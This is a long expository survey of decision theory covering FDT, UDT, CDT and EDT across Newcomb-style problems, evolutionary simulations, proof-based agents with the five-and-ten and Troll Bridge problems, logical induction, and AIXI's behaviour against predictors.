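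Schwarz's strangest case is "Procreation". You are deciding whether to have children, which you know would make you miserable. You have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT, and you would rather be miserable than never have existed. Suppose a happy life is worth 100 to you, a miserable one 90 and never existing 0. FDT recommends having children if there is more than a 10% chance that you wouldn't have existed had it recommended against them. You then end up with 90, although you already exist and could have had 100 by not having children.

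Some readers replied that the case is incoherent. If your father faced exactly your choice, then so did his father, and so on back to an ancestor whose existence didn't depend on anybody following FDT. That ancestor would have declined to have children, and the family would never have begun. Schwarz answered that you need only have *reason to believe* your father faced the same choice. This seems enough, because the first ancestor could have had a child for some other reason. From then on, FDT descendants keep having children and are miserable, whereas a CDT descendant has no children and is happy. Whether FDT or CDT does better depends on whether never being born counts as a loss to anyone.

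Schwarz fleshed out an example suggested by a reader of his post. On Monday Alice pays Fred $20 for walking her dog, and on Friday she asks for $9 back. She convinces him that on Monday she had worked out that FDT would tell him to return the money, which amused her, and that she would otherwise have paid him only $10. Under FDT, returning the $9 leaves Fred with $11 and keeping it leaves him with $10, so he should return it. But he already has the $20, and nothing will happen to him if he keeps the $9. The reader chose small sums because taking the extra $1,000 in Newcomb's problem looks greedy after such a large gift. Fred's payoffs have the same structure as those in the transparent Newcomb problem, but returning the $9 is much less appealing than leaving the extra $1,000.

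Schwarz also thinks cooperation and defiance often seem right because people's preferences can favour them. In his version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, both prisoners serve one year if they stay silent and five if they confess, and a lone confessor goes free while the other serves ten. A prisoner who minds her twin's years as much as her own should stay silent even under CDT. Her silence cuts their total from ten years to two if her twin is also silent, and the total is ten either way if her twin confesses. Similarly, an agent proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse a blackmailer. Schwarz would build a successful agent by giving it CDT and the right desires. One commenter objected that this blurs the distinction between an agent's goals and her strategy for reaching them.

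### An evolutionary test

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) tests the theories in a simulated population of about 10,000 agents. The agents meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. The first version starts with equal numbers of agents who always defect (as CDT agents would), agents who always cooperate, and FDT agents. Before each game, an agent receives a signal of its opponent's type that is right 90% of the time. After about 100 rounds, the program copies 1% of the agents, favouring high scorers, and removes 1%, favouring low scorers. It also gives 0.1% a random new type.

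Topper reports that FDT performs well, and the payoffs help to explain this. If FDT agents cooperate with anyone who looks like an FDT agent and defect against everyone else, they average 6.8 points a game in the first generation, compared with 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators. FDT agents outscore defectors only because of the games they play with one another, in which they average 6.7. A defector who meets an FDT agent averages 4.3. Against defectors and cooperators, FDT agents do slightly worse than defectors do.

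But two FDT agents act alike here because the program gives them the same rule, and they recognise each other because it gives them a signal. Topper also considers players who aren't exact twins, and sets by hand the probability that an opponent's act will match the agent's own. With these payoffs, cooperating is better if that probability is above 75%, and the example uses 80%. Agents with no decision theory would do just as well by following the rule "cooperate with anyone who seems to carry your label". The simulation shows that selective cooperators prosper if they can recognise one another. It can't show how often agents outside a computer are correlated in this way, or that cooperating is rational for an agent whose opponent has already read the signal.

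Critics of FDT can accept Topper's result because they already distinguish a good disposition from a rational act. MacAskill would use CDT to judge both, and adds that the best way of deciding depends on the world. For example, if people burned FDT agents at the stake, you would want your child to follow some other theory. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* makes the distinction sharper, arguing that decision theories are about which decisions are wise, not about which dispositions to have or how to program an AI. A commenter called this definition "tendentious" because it settles the dispute in advance.

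### Commitment and the use of information

Demski thinks UDT provides a clearer standard than fairness, namely that its policy has the highest expected utility by the agent's own prior. MacAskill objects that this would make an agent ignore what she learns. He gives the example of someone who used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has now tried both and prefers hummus. He argues that, by her prior, she should still choose avocado.

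Demski replies that a policy can depend on what you have tasted, just as the best policy for Dai's urn depends on the balls already drawn. Even judged by the prior, choosing whichever sandwich you turn out to like has a higher expected value than always choosing avocado, so an updateless agent chooses hummus.

In the blackmail problem too, she can use information about how often the blackmailer errs, paying when the rate is above 0.1% and refusing when it is below. If she is someone who refuses, she can infer from a letter that the blackmailer has made a mistake this time. But she can't use this to save $999,000 by paying, because if her policy were to pay whenever she received a letter, the blackmailer would foresee it and send her one.

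An agent who updates can have the opposite problem, because information can make her poorer. I. J. Good argued in 1967 that an informed decision always has at least as much expected utility as an uninformed one, but Schwarz holds that this conclusion is false. The EDT agent who would pay for a blindfold in the transparent Newcomb problem is a counterexample, since seeing into box B costs her $979,000 in expectation. A UDT agent loses nothing by looking, but she has to leave $1,000 behind when she sees the million.

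Yudkowsky and Soares say that an FDT agent holding a blackmail letter would not want to switch to CDT, even briefly, and that as far as they know, FDT agents never want to abandon their theory in fair problems. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* disputes this for the version of FDT they published. It interprets that version as a theory that updates, and argues that an agent following it would convert to UDT before entering certain games if she knew they were coming. The objection doesn't necessarily apply to the version Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, in which the agent chooses a whole policy.

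## How could an agent know what depends on its decision function?

To use FDT's formula, an agent needs a graph of what would change if her decision function had a different output. In the examples so far, whoever described the problem also supplied the graph, by imagining different agents in the situation from outside it. An agent inside the world can't do that, so she has to find out which things around her compute or model her function, and what they would do if it returned an output it doesn't actually return.

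### A predictor who only asks where you were born

Suppose 99% of Scots take one box in Newcomb's problem and 99% of the English take both. One predictor runs the agent's code. Another looks up where the agent was born, and forecasts one-boxing for Scots and two-boxing for the English. Both are very accurate, but only the predictor who runs the code uses anything like the agent's decision function.

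MacAskill uses the birthplace predictor as an objection to FDT in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He also imagines a predictor who knows how the agent has acted before, and one who paints the transparent box in her favourite colour, knowing that she'll struggle to leave it behind. On the reading he thinks most natural, FDT treats these predictors' success as mere correlation and takes both boxes. Few methods of predicting people run their algorithm, so he concludes that FDT two-boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem, although one-boxing was supposed to be its main attraction.

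Demski suggested to MacAskill that FDT could accept two-boxing in these cases. MacAskill replied that the argument for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor works. But how it works does seem to matter with the birthplace predictor. Every English agent finds box B empty and every Scot finds it full, so within each nation the two-boxers leave $1,000 richer than the one-boxers. One-boxers are richer on average only because most of them are Scottish. An agent who knows where she was born, and knows that the predictor used only that, should take both boxes even under EDT.

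Usually an agent won't know how the predictor works, but she can average over the possible graphs, as Levinstein and Soares recommend. Let w be her probability that the forecast depends on her decision function, and suppose the predictor is 99% accurate if it does. One-boxing gains her w × $980,000 on average and costs her $1,000, so she should one-box if w is above about 0.001. An FDT agent will therefore one-box against almost any accurate predictor whose method she doesn't know, which greatly weakens MacAskill's claim about "most" versions.

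Even the birthplace case isn't entirely clear. If Scots one-box because most of them follow FDT, the predictor's statistics about Scots might have been different had FDT recommended taking both boxes. FDT doesn't specify whether a Scottish FDT agent should count that as dependence.

### Does the advice change too suddenly?

MacAskill also objects to how FDT treats the cases in between. Suppose a lesion makes people one-box and also causes the million to be in box B, through a process that involves no mind. FDT recommends two-boxing, for the same reason it recommends smoking in the smoking lesion problem. Now suppose instead that a person examines the lesion, sees that it will make the agent one-box, and puts the money in. This person is making a prediction, so FDT's defenders presumably want to one-box. MacAskill asks why it should matter that the lesion's influence passes through somebody's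 mind, and what FDT should recommend if that person only half understands what he is doing.

In a second series of cases, the lesion gradually becomes more complicated until it resembles a predictor. FDT's advice has to switch somewhere in each series, and MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could make the difference.

Defenders of FDT reply that every expected utility theory has switching points. If one act is worth 1 and another 0.999, a slight change in the problem can reverse their order. A CDT agent who is unsure whether her act influences the box will also switch acts at some probability of influence.

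This is a good reply if dependence comes in degrees. As the predictor becomes more like a model of the agent, the difference her choice makes to the probability of a full box would rise smoothly from zero to 0.98. She would switch from two-boxing to one-boxing at 0.001, where the two acts are worth the same, so a wrong choice near that point would lose her very little. But if a system either computes her function or doesn't, the difference jumps from zero to 0.98 in one step, and the value of one-boxing jumps by $980,000 relative to two-boxing. FDT has no account of how dependence weakens as a copy becomes less exact, and it needs one to avoid the jump.

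### Is there a fact about which algorithm something runs?

MacAskill doubts that there is any objective fact about which algorithm a physical system is running. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours would not and omits it wherever ours would show one. It might compute the sum and then reverse the sign, or it might run the same algorithm as ours in a country where a minus sign means that a number is positive. In his view, there are only two physical processes, and the rest depends on how we choose to read their displays. Whether Newcomb's predictor runs the agent's algorithm would then also depend on an arbitrary choice of notation.

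The minus signs may not matter much to FDT. Both displays would be different if the sum had a different answer, however we read the signs. Similarly, a predictor who writes "2" in her notes when she expects one-boxing still fills the box for one-boxers.

A more serious difficulty is that most accounts of computation rely on a mapping from physical states to the states of an algorithm. If we can choose the mapping freely, many physical processes each run many algorithms at once. Suppose part of the US economy happened to match the agent's algorithm. When she imagined her algorithm returning a different answer, she would have to imagine a different economy too, and the difference in the economy could easily matter more than the money in the boxes.

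FDT's defenders agree that a successful account of computation shouldn't have this consequence. They point out that other theories need such an account too, since anyone who thinks that minds are computations needs there to be a fact about which computations a brain performs. They also say that an agent's probabilities are already partly subjective, so her beliefs about what depends on what might be as well. But they concede that more indeterminacy is worse than less. If an agent may choose which links to believe in, it's hard to see how two-boxing could be a mistake under FDT.

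Even if there is a fact about what depends on an agent's decision function, the agent still has to discover it. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent would recognise its own algorithm in an opponent if the algorithm were written in an unfamiliar programming language or deliberately disguised. Recognising exact copies wouldn't be enough either, because an opponent might do what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise, or might act on a rough model of the agent that never refers to its algorithm directly.

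### Supposing that a fixed program does something else

Even if the agent has found everything that computes her decision function, she still has to work out what would happen if the function returned each possible answer. It actually returns only one, so the other cases are mathematically false. To reason about them, she needs *logical counterfactuals*, statements about what would be true if a fixed mathematical fact were different.

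It isn't obvious how to imagine a world in which a sum has a different answer. When MacAskill tries to imagine the closest such world, he finds that either all of mathematics has to change or, since anything follows from a contradiction, every mathematical statement is true. The laws of physics rely on mathematics, so he ends up with a world without atoms, and therefore without boxes to choose between.

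Conditional probability doesn't help, because it is undefined for any act the agent is certain she won't perform. An ideal Bayesian reasoner is certain of every logical truth, so if she knows her own code, she knows what it returns and is certain she won't do anything else.

Supposing that her hardware sometimes fails could make her slightly uncertain and so give her a number, but the number may be wrong. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that will almost certainly take a poor option and takes the best one only if it is hit by cosmic rays. If it supposes that it takes the best option, it infers that it has probably been damaged and would pay a lot to be reset. It may therefore judge the best option to be worse than the poor one, even though taking the best option wouldn't cause any damage.

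### Looking for proofs

One way to make UDT precise is to replace probabilities with proofs. Vladimir Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), based on ideas that he developed with Nesov, treats the universe as a program U and the agent as a program A inside it. A() is the agent's choice and U() is the payoff. For Newcomb's problem, the universe works as follows:

1. Run A. If it returns 1, put $1,000,000 in box B, and otherwise leave the box empty.
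2. Run A again. If it returns 1, pay out box B, and otherwise pay out both boxes.

The agent has the text of both programs. It also has a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. For each act a, it looks for a payoff u such that the system proves:

A() = a → U() = u

The arrow is the "if … then" of formal logic, which is false only when the first part is true and the second is false. Once the agent has a payoff for every act, it takes the act with the highest payoff.

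In Newcomb's problem, an agent that searches for proofs can prove that A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000 and that A() = 2 → U() = 1,000. Both proofs follow from the text of U alone, by substituting the same answer in both places where U runs A. The agent therefore takes one box. It doesn't need a graph or any influence on the past, and it doesn't need to be told where its copies are. If the universe contains a disguised copy and the agent can prove that the copy always gives the same answers, a proof about the payoff will take this into account. For simple enough universes, proof search therefore solves the problem of finding copies.

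The agent consults a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that determines whether a given sentence has a proof, so it isn't a practical program. Slepnev and others wanted to define the best choice before looking for ways to approximate it. But the definition has a problem even in a much easier decision than Newcomb's.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that wants money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. The universe pays whatever the agent takes, so U() = 5 if A() = 5, and U() = 10 if A() = 10. Suppose the agent spends a long time looking for a proof of some sentence of the form "A() = 5 → U() = x, and A() = 10 → U() = y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

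Surely it takes the $10. But consider this sentence, S:

(A() = 5 → U() = 5) and (A() = 10 → U() = 0)

The second half looks false, but the agent can prove S if it searches for long enough. The proof uses Löb's theorem, which applies to systems like Peano arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S itself. The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose S is provable. The agent will then find a proof of it, see that 5 is greater than 0, and take the $5.
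2. The universe will then pay $5, so the first half of S is true.
3. Since the agent takes the $5, "A() = 10" is false. An if-then sentence with a false first part counts as true, so the second half of S is true as well.
4. So if S is provable, S is true. The formal system can carry out this reasoning, because it has the text of both programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, S is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

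Each of these steps is valid, and S is true. The agent takes the $5 because it has proved that taking the $10 leads to $0, which is only vacuously true, because the agent doesn't take the $10. Researchers call this a *spurious counterfactual*. Thinking longer doesn't help the agent, and it can't learn from experience because it never takes the $10.

A person who knows she will take the $10 can also have an absurd belief about the option she won't take. When she imagines taking the $5, she may think "I'd have to be blind". This belief is harmless because she still takes the $10. The formal agent's absurd belief is about the $10, so it takes the $5 instead and ends up with $5 less.

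### Playing chicken with the universe

Looking for short proofs first fixes the case above, because the proof that taking the $10 pays $10 is very short. It may fail in more complicated universes, because genuine proofs get longer there, while spurious proofs can be short and don't get much longer. An earlier version of the theory limited the length of proofs, but Slepnev objected that the right limit can't be worked out from the universe's program.

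One of Slepnev's readers proposed calling an if-then sentence "silly" if the easiest way to prove it is to refute its first part or prove its second. Slepnev answered that somebody could tamper with the formal system to make some proofs longer than others, and so lead the agent back into the same kind of trap. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* argues against a related proposal by Scott Garrabrant. It uses a universe in which one act yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while the other act yields 5.

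Nesov's repair is stranger but works better. The agent first checks whether the system can prove that the agent won't perform some act. If it finds such a proof, it performs that act immediately. This is called the "chicken rule" because the agent is playing chicken with the universe.

This rules out the spurious proof, provided the system proves only truths. Suppose the system could prove that A() = 10 → U() = 0. It can also prove the true sentence A() = 10 → U() = 10, and the two together prove that the agent doesn't take the $10. But the agent would then take the $10 at once, so the system would have proved something false. Without the spurious proof, the agent finds the correct values and takes the $10. The same reasoning completes the argument for one-boxing in Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem.

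Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, shows that an agent's choice can depend on the order in which it searches for proofs. His agent tries payoffs for each act in a known order and records the first one it can prove. If it tries $5 first for taking the five and $0 first for taking the ten, it takes the five. Only starting with the highest possible payoff for every act guarantees the best result, whatever the real payoffs are. If the agent could then prove that it won't perform an act, that act would get the highest score and the agent would perform it, as under the chicken rule. Soares and Fallenstein's version of proof-based UDT has this protection because it goes through the outcomes from best to worst.

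Benson-Tilsen is not entirely happy with this result, because the agent protects itself by undermining its self-knowledge. It also isn't clear that an agent would keep the chicken rule if it could edit its own program. His theorem applies only to one simple class of agents. A later version of the theory, written in the modal logic of provability, doesn't need a separate chicken rule.

The repair also fails when the agent evaluates another program's options. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always returns "Low", in a world where "High" would pay 3, "Medium" 2 and "Low" 1. Proof-based UDT can prove that this program never returns "Medium", so it can also prove that returning "Medium" would pay 3, and it may recommend "Medium" as the best option. The agent avoids such proofs about its own options because it is set to take any action it proves impossible, but the "Low" program has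 no such rule. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether asking what such a program could have done makes any more sense than asking what a rock with "Low" written on it could have done.

Proofs can also put a clever agent at a disadvantage. In a game of Slepnev's, a human and a UDT agent each write down a number from 0 to 10, and each gets their own number in dollars if the two numbers total no more than 10. The human has heard that UDT is a superb predictor, so he writes 9. The agent simulates him, sees the 9 and writes 1.

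### Being unsure about mathematics

Many of these problems arise because the agent can work out too much. Real reasoners are often unsure of mathematical facts, including what a program will return, even when they can read its code. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for this, since it requires certainty about every logical truth.

In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues introduced *logical induction*, a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It works like a market in which simple programs trade contracts that each pay 1 if a given statement turns out to be true. A contract's price, between 0 and 1, serves as the statement's probability. A theorem prover slowly adds new results as the programs trade. The prices must prevent any efficient trader from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A simple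 program could exploit a pattern that the prices missed, so the market learns such patterns long before it has proofs. For example, it comes to assign a probability of about 1/10 to each possible value of a distant digit of π.

A logical inductor can therefore be unsure what its own program will return, so conditional probabilities are now defined. But Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows that the five-and-ten problem comes back. Suppose a trader that starts with most of the market's money bets heavily that the payoff will be terrible if the agent takes the $10. The agent believes the prices and takes the $5. The bet is void because its condition didn't come true, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bet next time.

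The usual remedy is to make the agent experiment by occasionally taking each option at random. It then discovers that the $10 bill is worth $10, and takes it nearly every time. But a random act can have different consequences from the same act done on purpose. Suppose an employer can read an applicant's code and wants a security guard who won't steal. A single random theft might go unpunished, but an applicant whose policy is to steal won't get the job. An agent that learned about theft only from its random experiments would therefore misjudge the consequences of choosing to steal.

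Experimenting also fails in Newcomb's problem. Garrabrant adds a large reward that the agent gets if a predictor expects it to take the $5. The predictor knows exactly as much as the agent, so it can't tell when the agent is about to experiment. In the experiments, taking the $10 always earns an extra $5 and never affects the prediction. From this data the agent learns to reason like a two-boxer, so it takes the $10 and misses the large reward.

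Garrabrant's second obstacle concerns updatelessness. Suppose Omega plays counterfactual mugging with a distant digit of π instead of a coin, counting even as heads and odd as tails. A UDT agent should pay if the digit is odd, because she does what looked best before anybody had worked out the digit. With an ordinary coin, a Bayesian agent can do this by going back to her prior. A logical inductor has no such prior, because it doesn't form its later beliefs by conditioning its first ones on evidence.

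### Letting an earlier stage choose the policy

Demski's answer is to go back to an earlier state of the market. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), he has the agent run its logical inductor for a short time and use the prices at that point to choose a policy. It then runs the inductor for much longer, and the policy determines what to do with the better-informed prices:

policy = argmaxₚ E_f(n)(U | policy = p), and then act = policy(Pₙ)

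Pₙ is the state of the market at stage n, when the agent has to act. The agent chooses its policy at an earlier stage, f(n), and E_f(n) is the expected utility according to the prices at that stage. If f is the logarithm to base 10, an agent that acts at stage 1,000,000 uses a policy chosen at stage 6. Now and then the agent picks a policy at random to learn what different policies lead to.

The agent takes the $10 in the five-and-ten problem once it has experimented enough. It pays Omega if the digit of π is too hard to compute by stage f(n), because paying still looks like a good bet at that stage. It refuses to pay in XOR blackmail. It also one-boxes against a predictor with less computing power than its own. By stage n it can see exactly what such a predictor has done, and an agent that chose its act then would take both boxes. At stage f(n) it can't see this yet, and the predictor can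 foresee which policy the agent will choose at an early stage, so the policy of one-boxing earns more.

The method's results depend on f, and Demski has no principled way to choose it. If the agent chooses its policy too late, it already knows the digit of π and refuses to pay. If it chooses too early, the market has run only briefly and its prices may be unreliable. Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" and says it provides no insight. Still, it changes the question. He suggests that there may be no single correct set of logical counterfactuals, only views of the problem from different levels of knowledge, some more useful than others.

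Years later, in comments on the post, Richard Ngo asked whether an earlier stage could decide how early the policy choice should be. Martín Soto replied that extra stages only move the trade-off to a different stage, because choosing "too early" means knowing too little and choosing "too late" means knowing too much. Unless you already know which information to ignore, you can't be sure of avoiding both. Demski would rather look to human intuitions about what to be updateless about. He says an agent that ignores too much can hand control to beings we don't believe exist, and one that ignores too little can miss chances to cooperate.

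That argument seems hard to refute. For an ordinary coin toss, "before the evidence" means before the coin landed. The digit of π was always fixed, so the agent has no natural earlier moment to go back to.

### Troll Bridge

There is also a problem that no choice of f solves if f keeps growing. An agent can stay put and get 5, or cross a bridge and get 10. A troll will blow up the bridge, leaving the agent with 0, but only if the agent crosses as one of its random experiments rather than because it has decided to.

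The agent should obviously cross. But suppose it could prove that crossing leads to 0. It would then choose to stay, so it would cross only as an experiment, and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if the agent can prove that crossing leads to 0, crossing does lead to 0. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove that crossing leads to 0, and it stays. Demski offers this only as a proof sketch. Paul Christiano doubted it in the comments and asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the money wanted to cross. Demski answered that the trader would go bankrupt because of the theorem, at least if the price of a statement jumps to 1 as soon as somebody proves it.

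In another version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent's logic is inconsistent. *Troll Bridge* compares this with the smoking lesion. The EDT agent gives up smoking because smoking would be a sign of a lesion, and the logical agent won't cross because crossing would be a sign that its logic is inconsistent. The act doesn't cause the fault in either case. If the comparison is right, conditioning on the output of one's algorithm can repeat EDT's mistake about smoking, which FDT was supposed to avoid.

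*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* discusses possible ways to get the agent across the bridge, but has "not yet concretely constructed any way out". One idea is to loosen the connection between proof and belief, so that the agent doesn't become certain of a statement as soon as it proves it. This can block the argument, but it's hard to say how loose the connection should be.

In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport study the related question of when a UDT agent will keep its properties over time. Earlier researchers had studied agents that must *prove* that their actions meet some standard, and Löb's theorem was a serious obstacle there too. Demski and colleagues instead use agents that maximise expected utility, and sketch some basic results for several versions of UDT. Whether an agent would keep using UDT is a separate question from how it should evaluate an output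 it will never give. Other researchers try to avoid logical counterfactuals by making the agent uncertain about its own policy.

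## What does AIXI do in Newcomb's problem?

Unlike the proof-based agents in the last section, which can read the program of the universe they live in, a learning agent has to work out from experience what kind of world it is in. AIXI, an agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, starts with some probability for every computable hypothesis about its surroundings. It updates on what it sees and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No real machine could run it, but its definition is exact enough that we can work out much of what it would do against a predictor.

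### The universal prior

AIXI's prior comes from Ray Solomonoff's theory of learning. Take a universal computer U, which can run any program, and feed it random bits. Sometimes the bits form a program that makes the computer print something. Solomonoff's prior probability for a string x is the probability that the output begins with x:

M(x) = Σₚ 2^(−|p|), where the sum covers every program p whose output begins with x

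Here |p| is the length of the program in bits. A 10-bit program adds about a thousandth to the sum and a 20-bit program about a millionth, so strings that a short program can print are much more probable than random-looking strings of the same length. This is a very good way to learn. Suppose the data come from a computable source, and a predictor who knows the source makes E errors in total. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a result that Solomonoff's method makes at most E errors plus a term of order √E.

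An agent needs a prior over environments, because what it sees depends partly on what it does. At each step t, AIXI performs an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ. An environment ν gives the probability of a series of percepts for each series of actions. The universal prior is a weighted sum of environments:

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σᵥ wᵥ · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

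Every weight wᵥ is positive, and environments with shorter programs get more weight. The sum covers every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, including all computable ones. Some of these environments eventually stop producing percepts, so their probabilities can add up to less than one.

With a lifetime of m steps, AIXI chooses its next action by this rule:

aₜ = argmax_{aₜ} Σ_{eₜ} max_{aₜ₊₁} Σ_{eₜ₊₁} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{eₘ} (rₜ + … + rₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)

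AIXI calculates backwards from the last step. For every history that could lead up to that step, it finds the best final action. It then averages over the percepts that could come just before that action, finds the best action one step earlier, and repeats this until it reaches the present.

### Actions come from outside

The double bar in these formulas means that an environment takes actions as inputs. It doesn't assign them probabilities, so no environment predicts what AIXI will do. If h is the history so far and wᵥ(h) is the weight of ν after AIXI has updated on h, then AIXI's probability for the next percept is:

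ξ(eₜ | h, aₜ) = Σᵥ wᵥ(h) · ν(eₜ | h, aₜ)

The weight wᵥ(h) doesn't depend on the action that AIXI is considering, so AIXI never treats that action as evidence about which environment it is in.

Environments must also be *chronological*, meaning that the percept at step t may depend on the actions up to step t but not on later ones. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, build this rule into the universal computer, which reads actions only up to step t before it prints the percept eₜ. The rule restricts only what the agent sees and when. A program can represent hidden events in any order, and it needn't determine what is in a closed box until somebody opens it.

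Neither paper applies these definitions to Newcomb's problem. The next three cases are an informal derivation from the definitions, not published theorems.

### Opaque boxes, many rounds

Suppose AIXI plays the opaque game repeatedly with a predictor who is always right. In each round, AIXI chooses first and then sees what was in box B. One possible program reads the action, puts the million in box B if the action is "one box", and leaves the box empty otherwise. The chronological rule allows this because AIXI sees the content only after it has acted. The program is short and fits every round AIXI will play.

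In rival programs, the content doesn't depend on the current action, so taking both boxes always brings in an extra $1,000. Let w be the total weight of the programs in which the action sets the content. For the current round alone, one-boxing is better than two-boxing by:

w × $999,000 − (1 − w) × $1,000 = w × $1,000,000 − $1,000

So AIXI one-boxes if w is above 0.001. EDT and CDT both apply this cutoff to the gap p₁ − p₂, which for AIXI equals w. Under the universal prior, each extra bit of program length roughly halves a hypothesis's weight. If a single rival fits the data equally well, AIXI therefore still one-boxes when the program that reads the action is nine bits longer than the rival, but takes both boxes when it is ten bits longer.

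Experience can raise w. A rival program has to reproduce the pattern of full and empty boxes, which is also the pattern of AIXI's own choices. If those choices have been irregular, encoding the pattern takes about one bit per round, while the program that reads the action needs no extra bits.

A regular pattern of choices is a weaker test. If AIXI has always taken both boxes, the very short hypothesis "box B is always empty" fits just as well as the hypothesis that the action sets the content. But AIXI also plans ahead. Suppose these are the only two hypotheses and a million rounds remain. Taking one box once loses $1,000 if box B is always empty, but leads to a gain of about $999,000 a round if the action sets the content. The experiment is worth making if w is above roughly one in a billion. Similarly, an AIXI that has always one-boxed may come to suspect that box B is always full. If it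 is confident enough, it takes both boxes, finds B empty and drops the hypothesis.

So AIXI should end up one-boxing nearly all the time, because it relies on a program in which its act determines what is in the box. This amounts to backward causation, since the predictor in Newcomb's problem fills the box before AIXI acts. A CDT agent who believed that her choice could affect the past would one-box too. AIXI gets the million by relying on a false hypothesis that correctly predicts everything it sees, and FDT was supposed to make such a hypothesis unnecessary.

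### Transparent boxes

If both boxes are transparent, AIXI sees the content of box B before it acts. In every environment that the prior covers, the chronological rule makes the probability of that percept independent of what AIXI does next. The action therefore can't determine the content under any hypothesis, so w is exactly zero and no evidence can raise it. If AIXI sees the million and understands that the boxes pay out what they show, it takes both, as CDT and EDT agents do. Like them, it usually finds box B empty.

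If the transparent game is repeated, AIXI could learn that leaving box A in one round makes a full box B more likely in the next, and give up $1,000 now to improve its chances later. A CDT agent with a reputation to protect would do the same. In the last round, AIXI takes both boxes because it has no later rounds to influence. Similarly, in Parfit's hitchhiker problem, AIXI has already had the ride when it decides whether to pay, so it won't pay unless it expects to need another ride.

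### A single opaque game

If AIXI plays the opaque version only once, it has no earlier rounds of its own to learn from. Its hypotheses still include programs in which its action determines what is in the opaque box. Whether those programs have enough weight to make AIXI one-box depends on the prior and on what AIXI already knows about the world. Participants in a long forum debate disagreed about what it would do.

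Those who expected two-boxing imagined an experienced AIXI that has watched the predictor fill boxes in advance for 1,000 other people and forecast nearly every choice correctly. Its own two boxes have sat untouched throughout. The obvious explanation is ordinary physics plus a predictor who is good at reading people, which means AIXI's opaque box is already full or already empty. A program in which AIXI's next action determines the contents needs an extra mechanism that lets the action reach the predictor without affecting anything AIXI has seen so far. AIXI therefore gives such programs very little weight and takes both boxes. The predictor can foresee this by following the same short argument, without running AIXI, so she leaves the opaque box empty.

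The other side replied that if AIXI has good evidence that the predictor will be right about it, then the leading programs must link its action to what is in the opaque box. If they don't, AIXI hasn't understood that it is in Newcomb's problem. One participant thought a program could include this link with fewer than a hundred extra bits, while a camera delivers far more information than that in a fraction of a second. He also denied that such a program involves anything magical, because in a deterministic world, an agent who one-boxes and an agent who two-boxes must have started from different initial states, and a predictor could have read the difference. Giving the program a list of actions at the outset is a crude way to represent this.

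Another suggestion was a program that treats the box as full and then runs forever without output if AIXI takes both boxes. The prior includes programs like this. A defender of two-boxing asked what evidence could favour it over the same program without the check. There seems to be none, because the two programs make the same predictions about everything AIXI sees before it chooses. For the same reason, the camera's information doesn't help. Evidence can make up for a program's extra length only if the shorter program predicts that evidence less well.

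Both sides agreed that AIXI wouldn't attribute the predictor's success with other people to chance. Listing 1,000 forecasts and 1,000 choices separately takes about 1,000 bits more than listing the choices once and adding that the forecasts match. A program can explain the match by having the predictor examine the other players' brains. But it can't do this for AIXI, whose actions come from outside the program, so it has to specify the predictor's forecast for AIXI separately. A fixed forecast of "one box" or "two boxes" takes about one bit. A rule that copies AIXI's next action probably takes more, and nobody in the debate worked out how many.

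The nine-bit limit suggests that the two-boxing side has the better case. Even a rule that needs thirty extra bits would have a weight of only about one in a billion, and with no later rounds, AIXI would have no reason to experiment. AIXI would still one-box if it had already met several predictors who were right about its own choices, or if the rule needed few extra bits. That number depends on the choice of universal computer, so the definition of AIXI alone doesn't settle the case.

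### A predictor that contains AIXI

In the standard explanation of FDT, the predictor runs a copy of the agent. AIXI can't consider this possibility, because no environment in its prior can compute what AIXI does.

To see why, suppose that some program could compute AIXI's action for every history. We could then use it to build an environment with two actions that rewards only the action AIXI is *not* about to take, so AIXI would never get a reward there. This environment would be computable, so it would have a positive weight in the prior, and it would never make a wrong prediction, so its weight would never fall below its starting value. AIXI would therefore always see some fixed chance of a reward from the other action, while learning that its own choices bring none. Eventually it would switch, and the program would have computed its action incorrectly.

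Leike and Hutter prove that, for the standard version of AIXI with an infinite horizon, no program can even produce a series of guesses about its action that eventually settles on the right one. One obstacle is that two actions may have exactly the same value, which is very hard to establish. The other is that the standard definition of value considers only futures in which percepts keep coming forever. Such guesses become possible with a different definition of value and an agent that accepts actions within a small margin of the best. But no program can compute this agent's actions exactly, so the agent isn't among its own hypotheses either.

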